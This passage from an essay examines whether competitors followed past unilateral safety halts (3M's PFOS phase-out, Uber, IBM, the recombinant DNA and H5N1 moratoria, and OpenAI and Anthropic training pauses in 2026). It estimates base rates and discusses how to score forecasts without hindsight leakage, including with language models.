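It still seems fair to call the halt voluntary. Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, argues that the EPA would have found it very difficult, if not impossible, to ban the chemical. The agency had much thinner evidence against PFOS than against asbestos, and a court had thrown out its asbestos ban even though it spent nearly ten years on the rule and compiled a 45,000-page record.

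Higgins concludes that 3M mainly wanted to do the right thing, and that fear of lawsuits played at most a minor part. That conclusion relies partly on interviews with 3M and the EPA, and it now looks too generous. In 2018, 3M paid $850 million to settle a Minnesota lawsuit over PFAS contamination. Investors may have recognized the legal risk early. 3M's share price rose by 5% after the announcement, and Higgins notes that some people attributed the rise to lower expected liability. If rivals faced the same risk, it was another common cause of their decisions and 3M's.

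#### A slow trigger

Uber stopped its cars at once, whereas 3M phased out production gradually. 3M planned to end most production by the end of 2000. It expected output of POSF, the compound from which it made PFOS products, to reach zero by the end of 2002, according to OECD's *Draft Assessment of Perfluorooctane Sulfonate (PFOS) and Its Salts* (2002). It still forecast worldwide production of 3,665 tonnes for 2000. A 60-day period starting on 16 May ended on 15 July, long before 3M had stopped, so a rival that had decided to follow on the same schedule could easily have appeared to be doing nothing.

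3M also kept making stain repellents. It switched to a shorter molecule with four carbon atoms and reportedly went on making such chemicals for years, according to ITRC's *2.4 PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*. The PFOS halt was permanent, though, and 3M later announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025, as noted in *Essential Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) in Our Society of the Future*.

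#### Thirteen possible rivals

Even in 2002, regulators were not sure which companies besides 3M made PFOS. The OECD assessment lists 13 others that sold PFOS-related chemicals, according to trade directories. Nine were in Italy, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and one each in Brazil, China, India and Russia. The OECD could confirm only two of the 13, Miteni in Italy and Dainippon Ink and Chemicals in Japan. The 13 together produced much less than 3M.

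None of these companies seems to have announced within 60 days that it would stop. Governments responded faster, as 3M's announcement prompted several OECD countries to agree two weeks later, on 29 and 30 May, to start collecting evidence on the hazards of PFOS. 3M's decision may have influenced its competitors more by alerting regulators than by setting an example.

Over the following months, 3M and several other chemical manufacturers introduced PFOS-free alternatives, according to Higgins. None of the five responses describes this well. The other manufacturers were competing for 3M's old customers, which resembles acceleration, but without the chemical that 3M had judged unsuitable. If a company halts because of a hazard, that is close to the best result it could hope for.

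By the third anniversary, in May 2003, some smaller producers had probably stopped. Qian (2009), in *PFOS-related Actions Taken by China*, quotes China's representative at an international meeting as saying that "a number of foreign enterprises", including 3M, had ended production, but it is hard to establish which others had. In the OECD's *Results of Survey on Production and Use of PFOS, PFAS and PFOA* (2005), one country reported that all its production had ceased in 2002. Respondents included the United States and Belgium, where 3M had plants, so this could easily be 3M's exit and not a rival's.

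Production certainly continued elsewhere. The same survey found two countries still making PFOS-related chemicals in 2003, and OECD (2006), which included later answers, put the number at four. Small-scale production went on for some years in Germany and Italy, according to GGKP (2024), a review by an international environmental partnership. Miteni, the one confirmed Italian producer, was therefore probably still making PFOS at the three-year deadline.

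#### New production in China

Large-scale PFOS production in China began in 2003, after 3M and others had stopped, according to the Chinese representative quoted by Qian. Yao, in *Obstacles In Risk Management On PFOS In China*, puts output at less than 50 tons in 2004 and more than 200 tons in 2006, when 15 companies were making it. About half went to Brazil, the European Union and Japan. GGKP gives a higher early figure of about 100 tonnes in 2003 or 2004, but agrees that output was later roughly 200 tonnes a year.

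This is clearly acceleration, the response that companies considering a pause tend to fear most. 3M's exit was probably one cause. Growing demand inside China and the restrictions that other countries had begun to impose also contributed. *Industrial source identification and emission estimation of perfluorooctane sulfonate in China* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2013) mentions this growing demand alongside demand from overseas.

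However, 200 tonnes is only about 5% of the 3,665 tonnes that 3M had expected to make in 2000. The four countries that still reported production to the OECD for 2005 made a total of between 73 and 162 tonnes of PFOS-related compounds. Rivals replaced some of 3M's output, but world production still fell by roughly 90%. 3M had made most of the world's supply, many customers could switch to alternatives, and, according to ITRC, a company starting production in the United States would have needed an EPA review. Without those conditions, the new producers might have replaced much more of 3M's output.

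#### DuPont and PFOA

3M's phase-out also covered PFOA, a related chemical used to make non-stick coatings and other fluoropolymers. DuPont, which had been buying PFOA from 3M, says it began making the chemical for its own use in 2002 so that customers with critical applications would not run short. It says there was no replacement at the time and that it believed it could make PFOA safely.

The start date is slightly uncertain. DuPont's *January 2003 Baseline C-8 Sampling* (2003) describes water samples taken at a plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, in the last week of January 2003, during the "initial activation" of production. Either date is well after the 60-day deadline and before the three-year one.

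Whether DuPont counts as a rival is debatable. It bought PFOA from 3M and started making its own because 3M was ending production, but it also sold stain repellents that competed with 3M's Scotchgard. A list of rivals limited to companies already making PFOA on 16 May 2000 would have missed DuPont and most of the new Chinese producers.

#### The question on 16 May 2000

The basic question might have been, "Will another producer of PFOS commit to stop making it by the deadline?" A useful set of questions would also have covered new production.

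| Version of the question | By 15 July 2000 | By 16 May 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Another existing producer commits to stop making PFOS | No known case | Probably yes, but it is unclear which |
| Producers in Italy stop making PFOS | No | Probably no |
| Large-scale production of PFOS begins in China | No | Unclear |
| DuPont starts making PFOA | No | Yes |
| 3M itself has stopped making PFOS | No | Probably yes |

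The answer for China is unclear because the sources give only the year production began, 2003, and the deadline falls in mid-May of that year. The answer is Yes only if production began by then. A deadline at the end of 2003 would have avoided the problem, but nobody could have known that in 2000.

The time allowed matters much more for PFOS than for the other two halts. At 60 days, every version of the question either resolves No or has no known Yes case, so forecasting 0% for all of them would have scored almost perfectly. At three years, the same forecast would have been badly wrong about DuPont and probably wrong about the smaller producers.

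Rivals' responses to 3M's halt kept changing after the first three years. In 2006 eight major companies joined an EPA programme to cut PFOA and related chemicals by 95% by 2010 and work towards eliminating them by 2015, according to *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment*. DuPont says it completed its own phase-out in 2015. China stopped making PFOS in 2021, according to GGKP, after an international treaty had restricted it. A forecasting question about DuPont's response would resolve as no change after 60 days, acceleration after three years and a halt after 15 years, though by then regulators had influenced DuPont far more than 3M's example had.

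## Whether past halts can be used to score forecasts

Suppose a forecasting site described Uber's position on 19 March 2018 and asked people which rivals would stop their own tests. The site could score the answers the same afternoon, without waiting for another pause. A past halt can serve as a scoring case in this way if it meets five conditions:

- The trigger has a date.
- Someone can list the rivals without looking at what they did next.
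- There is a fixed time limit.
- Outsiders can check how each rival responded.
- The forecasters don't know the outcome.

IBM, Uber and 3M each halted on a known date, and it is easy to add a time limit to a question about their rivals. Hiding the outcome from forecasters is the hardest part, but listing the rivals fairly is also hard, because anyone drawing up Uber's list today knows that including Toyota and Nvidia makes the answer Yes.

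Two halts by scientists look more promising at first, because the people who stopped wrote down exactly which work they meant.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. On 26 July 1974, eleven American scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), an open letter in *Science*. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter set no end date. In February 1975, attendees at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

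Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, give the usual account, that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium despite widespread consternation. Paul Berg led the group behind the letter and Maxine Singer helped organise the conference, so this is the organisers' own assessment, made 20 years later. It may well be true, because the National Institutes of Health funded most of the projects and could withhold support, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But nobody seems to have listed the laboratories planning such experiments in July 1974 and checked whether each one complied.

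The date of the trigger is also not entirely clear. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how two of the signatories presented the recommendations at scientific meetings in Belgium and New York in May and June. A laboratory that stopped as soon as it heard about them would have paused before the trigger. Some Europeans also suspected the Americans' motives. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled someone complaining that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop", in which they would explore their own early results while a moratorium kept everyone else out.

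*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic techniques of gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium. The moratorium covered experiments, not patents, so the filing didn't break it, but a commercial competitor would hardly have thought Stanford had paused.

### Bird flu, 2012

On 20 January 2012, Ron Fouchier, Yoshihiro Kawaoka and colleagues from around the world announced a 60-day pause on any research that would make the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible in mammals (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). The teams led by Fouchier and Kawaoka had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers extended the pause and ended it after a year (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies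 for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025).

This pause has a clear date and scope, but nearly 40 researchers signed the announcement and paused together, so none of them was responding to a rival's pause. A forecaster could be asked only about laboratories that hadn't signed, and there doesn't appear to be a list of those.

The case is better suited to questions about how long a pause lasts. Someone who predicted in January 2012 that the pause would end on schedule would have been wrong. A question about whether the same research would be on hold three years later is harder to score. The voluntary pause was over by then, but in October 2014 the US government had stopped funding much of this work after safety lapses in federal laboratories that were unrelated to the ferret studies.

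Countries were also ready to resume at different times. When *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) called for the research to restart, Dutch advisers still considered existing laboratory conditions adequate, while Canada required the highest level of containment.

The H5N1 researchers had a common reason to stop. Fouchier acknowledged that they were worried about the government stepping in, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre. CIDRAP also relayed a report that they had modelled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. The two research halts therefore aren't fully independent.

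### Do scientists belong with companies?

Scientists can reasonably be compared to competing firms, since they race to publish first, they have competitors abroad, and in 1974 a valuable patent was at stake. But the scientists who stopped in 2012 did so by agreement, and those who stopped in 1974 were answering a direct appeal from leaders in their field. Antitrust law would make it difficult for AI companies to copy the 2012 pause without legal advice. Most of the scientists also depended on a few public funders, whereas AI companies answer to investors who may want them to keep going.

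Commercial pressure seems to have made restraint harder. Yi describes how, in the later race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules that came out of Asilomar. This is only one breach, but much more money was at stake than in 1974.

It therefore makes sense to leave both moratoria out of a base rate for how often rivals follow a unilateral pause. They would be more useful for forecasting whether an agreed pause would hold.

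### The cases side by side

| Halt | Common cause | Cost of stopping | Ease of checking | Rivals | Foreign competitors | Matching pause within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Shared worry about hazards | Delayed research | Hard | No list | Yes | Yes, according to the organisers |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Public controversy, fear of government action | Delayed research | Hard | No list | Yes | Nearly 40 researchers stopped together |
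| 3M, 2000 | New test results, regulators, possible lawsuits | About 2% of 3M's sales | Hard | 2 confirmed, up to 13 | Yes | No known case |
| Uber, 2018 | A fatal crash | High for taxi services, lower for suppliers | Fairly easy | At least 8 | Yes | Yes, Nvidia and arguably Toyota |
| IBM, 2020 | Protests and a police reform bill | Probably low for IBM | Fairly easy | At least 4 | Yes | Yes, Amazon |
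| OpenAI, August 2026 | Security incidents at several companies | Weeks of some training | Hard | 4 American, several Chinese | Yes | No known case |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | None obvious; a fault at OpenAI | 11 days of frontier training | Hard | As above | Yes | No clear case |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident, but shared concerns | At least 6 weeks of pretraining | Hard | As above | Yes | Open until 29 January |

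Foreign competitors were present every time, so their presence alone can't explain why rivals matched some halts and not others. Common causes were present in nearly as many cases. The amount the halting company gave up varied more, but it was often small compared with its whole business.

The company halts differ most clearly in how easy it was to check whether rivals also stopped. Rivals visibly matched the two halts in public view, where reporters could ask about cars on the road or sales to police. The halts with no known match were also the hardest to check. Rivals may be more willing to stop when people are watching, or some may have stopped without telling anyone. We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, and any base rate from the table partly measures how visible rivals' responses were.

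### Estimating a base rate

With so few cases, a simple percentage can be absurd. If rivals had matched the only halt on record, the rate would be 100%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious estimate:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of halts and k is the number that at least one rival matched. The formula gives the average estimate for someone who initially thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely and then saw these cases. With no cases, it gives 50%.

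Five halts remain after excluding the research moratoria and Anthropic's unfinished window. Rivals matched two of them, IBM's and Uber's, so the estimate is (2 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 43%. Even if the formula's assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 15% and 73%.

Recoding the disputed cases moves the estimate almost as much.

| Change to the coding | k | n | Estimate |
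|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| Count only close competitors that stop all the same work | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| Use only OpenAI's two pauses | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Count Anthropic's August disclosure as a trigger and OpenAI's September pause as a response | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| Add both research moratoria as matched | 4 | 7 | 56% |
| Count Anthropic's November delay as a response to OpenAI's September pause | 3 | 5 | 57% |
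| Leave out OpenAI's pauses because rivals may have paused privately | 2 | 3 | 60% |

A company that needs at least an even chance of being followed would get a different answer depending on which row it used. None of the codings is unreasonable, but the 50% and 57% rows rely on pauses that probably had other causes.

These are also estimates that *some* rival will follow. The chance that one particular rival will follow is lower, and one could estimate it by counting companies instead of halts. For IBM, the rivals with a known response are Amazon, Clearview AI, Idemia and NEC. For Uber, they are Toyota, Nvidia, BMW, Waymo and GM. Adding the two confirmed PFOS producers, and Anthropic once for each OpenAI pause, makes 13 responses. Three were matches, so the formula gives 4/15, or 27%.

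But these 13 cases aren't independent. Toyota and Nvidia were reacting to the same crash, and Nvidia already knew what Toyota had done. If responses to the same halt have a correlation of 0.5, the 13 carry only about as much information as seven independent ones. Including the other 11 possible PFOS producers would add only about half a case's worth of information, but the formula would count them as 11 new failures and cut the estimate from 27% to 15%.

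A better method is to count each halt once and let k be the sum, across halts, of the share of rivals that matched. The share is 1/4 for IBM, 2/5 for Uber and zero for the rest, so k is 0.65, n is 5, and the estimate is 1.65/7, or about 24%. The extra chemical companies no longer change the estimate. This is a sensible starting point for one rival, although much of the estimate still comes from the formula, since the plain average of the five shares is only 13%.

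### Famous halts and loaded questions

IBM's, Uber's and 3M's halts all made national news, and researchers may be more likely to find a halt if rivals followed it. A company that drops a product while everyone else keeps selling it may get one paragraph in the trade press. This could easily distort the base rate. If halts that rivals match are three times as likely to enter the record as halts they ignore, a true rate of 20% would look like

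(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) = 43%

which happens to be the first estimate above. The bias could also run the other way, since a halt that handed the market to a ruthless competitor makes a good story too.

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing halts without regard to what happened next. For example, they could take every safety suspension that companies in one industry announced in one year, then look up how rivals responded. Selection bias matters less for ranking forecasters than for estimating a base rate, because all the forecasters are scored on the same cases. But if rivals also paused in most of the chosen cases, the ranking will favour forecasters who tend to expect rivals to pause.

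Question writers who know the outcome can also reveal it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that news reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions written from old news tend to be about events that happened. One of their examples is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would ask in advance. A question about whether Amazon will impose a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition has the same flaw, because the detail suggests the answer. Using identical wording for every rival removes most of this problem.

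The choice of which questions to score can also leak answers. In 2021, it was uncertain whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. But a forecaster who knows the question is being scored in 2025 can infer that the answer is No, because a Yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of scoring. For a halt, that means waiting until the time limit has passed for every rival, and not adding cases early because a rival has already followed.

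### Disguising the cases

Psychologists and forecasting researchers can hide a known outcome by changing the names. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. One was an investment decision at British Steel. Green disguised the company, then asked a professor who had once worked there whether the description was still accurate.

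Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, extended this to eight cases, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' strike and two nations preparing for war. Participants chose among three to six possible decisions. In one experiment, four people said they recognised a case, and the researchers excluded their answers.

Experts were right 32% of the time and students 29%, compared with 28% for random guessing. Experts with at least five years' experience did slightly worse than those with less. Accuracy varied greatly between cases. Experts got 73% of their forecasts about the nurses right, but none of their eight forecasts about the takeover. The study covered only eight cases, so replacing one or two could have changed the averages noticeably. It also doesn't measure calibration. Some students estimated how often each decision would occur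 in 100 similar situations, but the researchers scored only whether the decision with the highest figure was the one actually made.

Even so, this is discouraging for anyone planning to ask a few specialists how Google would respond to a pause. Role-playing did better in Green's earlier study, where participants who acted out the six disputes reached the real decision 64% of the time. Game theorists predicted it 37% of the time, and people using unaided judgement 28%. A company considering a pause could ask outsiders to play its rivals' executives and see what they decide.

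Some halts would be easier to disguise than others. Describing 3M as a manufacturer withdrawing a coating ingredient might fool most people. But nearly all readers would recognise a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car in 2018, and leaving out the crash would remove the reason for the halt. Obscure halts are therefore better for scoring forecasts, and including more of them would also reduce the bias towards famous ones.

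### Can language models forget what happened?

If a language model's training data end before a halt, they can't include the outcome. In principle, such a model could forecast hundreds of old cases without hindsight. But current models were trained on text about everything in the table up to 2020, and instructing them to ignore it doesn't work well.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. They told the models to use only what anyone could have known before 2023. The models still did much better on questions whose answers were in their training data than on questions about later events. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap overall, and 33% for politics and geopolitics, compared with 91% for business. The models' written reasoning usually showed no sign that they were using knowledge from 2023 or later.

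Leaked answers may not explain all of the remaining gap. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that models also score better on the period just before their training data end because they legitimately know more about it. In the paper's own test, four of five leading models appeared to benefit from leaked answers on questions they couldn't have seen. The paper proves that scores alone can't separate leaked answers from better background knowledge, so a researcher needs an outside reference, such as a comparable model known not to have seen the answers.

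Their analysis also explains why famous halts are especially bad test cases. Leaked answers improve scores most when the outcome was surprising and widely reported, and even a faint memory of it can help. Suppose an honest forecast on 8 June 2020 would have given Amazon a 20% chance of following IBM. Amazon did follow, so the Brier score would be 0.64. If a model's vague memory of the news moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 60%, the score falls to 0.16, which is three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

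An older model avoids this, but it usually needs a search tool to learn the details of the case, and search results can also reveal the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, restricted searches to pages from before each question opened. At least one result still gave away the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some old pages had new paragraphs added later, and others showed current headlines in a sidebar. On 93 questions with such leaks, a model scored 0.242 (lower is better) when it saw only pages without leaks, hardly better than answering 50% every time. It scored 0.108 when it saw the pages with the strongest leaks.

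In an example from *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, a single article published after the forecast date raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecast from 0% to 92%.

Researchers have made progress on both problems. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models trained from scratch on text up to successive years. One whose training text ended in 2017 could forecast the response to Uber's halt without having been trained on reports of the crash. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a much earlier cutoff, which would need a lot of background information in its prompt before it could forecast anything about facial recognition. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so a poor score might only show that the model was weak.

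*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tests models on recent events using an offline archive and web searches screened to exclude later information. On 54 questions that also appeared on Polymarket, the best models roughly matched the market. A similar archive from early July 2026 would let researchers test models on OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, provided the models' training data ended before then. Developers' stated cut-off dates aren't fully reliable, so a margin of a few months would be wise. The test would be fair, but it would cover very few events.

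### Is AI too different?

Even with all these safeguards, someone could object that we can learn little about AI from chemical companies. A training pause may last 11 days and be invisible to outsiders, while 3M took more than two years to shut down its production. AI companies may also fear that a small lead will grow quickly once models help build their successors, which would give them a reason to carry on that Toyota didn't have.

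Some evidence suggests that imperfect comparisons are still worth making. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) describes a study in which experts thought of similar past cases and an administrator used these to forecast the outcomes of eight disputes. The forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Accuracy rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more, so the comparison can't show that the analogies alone made them more accurate.

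That suggests starting with other industries and giving more weight to AI pauses as they accumulate. By the table's figures, the chance that some rival follows is 60% for the three older company halts and 25% for OpenAI's two pauses. AI companies could be less likely to follow, their pauses could be harder to see, or the difference could be chance, since there are so few cases. Whether forecasting skill carries over is easier to test. If the people who best forecast other companies' halts also do best on AI pauses, the objection is much weaker.

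### Questions to fix before the next pause

Most of these difficulties disappear if forecasters answer before any company pauses. A forecasting site could keep a set of questions on, say, eight leading AI companies, five American and three Chinese, and update the list every quarter by a published rule. For each company that might pause first, forecasters would estimate the chance that each of the other seven begins a follow-on pause within 60 days, making 56 forecasts in all. If Google pauses, the site scores the seven forecasts in which Google pauses first and leaves the others open until the end of the quarter.

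The same definition of a pause should apply to all eight companies, whether they pause first or follow. A seven-day minimum would include OpenAI's September pause, which a 14-day minimum would miss. The window should open on the day of the first company's public announcement. Because Anthropic took about four months to disclose its April freeze, the site should wait at least six months after the window closes before settling the answers. Even then, the site can score only disclosed pauses, and this limit should be stated in the question.

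Forecasters should also estimate how likely each company is to pause in an ordinary 60-day period. Without that estimate, a site could mistake companies that pause often for companies that follow others. Once a pause is public and its reason is known, forecasters should have two days to submit a second set of answers. The site would score these separately to check whether forecasters had misjudged why a company would pause.

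The site can then compare each forecaster with the base rate. Suppose one of seven rivals follows. Giving every rival the 24% base rate would produce a Brier score of 0.132, slightly better than the 0.143 from giving them all 0%. A forecaster who gave the follower 50% and the others 10% would score 0.044, about two-thirds lower than the base rate. The base rate would then fall to 22% for the next pause, because only one in seven rivals had followed. Each pause should count equally in the final average, however many rivals there are.

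OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training twice between July and November 2026, so such a site might get its first results soon. It could collect more by opening similar questions within a day of a safety halt at any company, including makers of cars, drugs or chemicals. Nobody would have to disguise those cases, though they would be less relevant than AI pauses.
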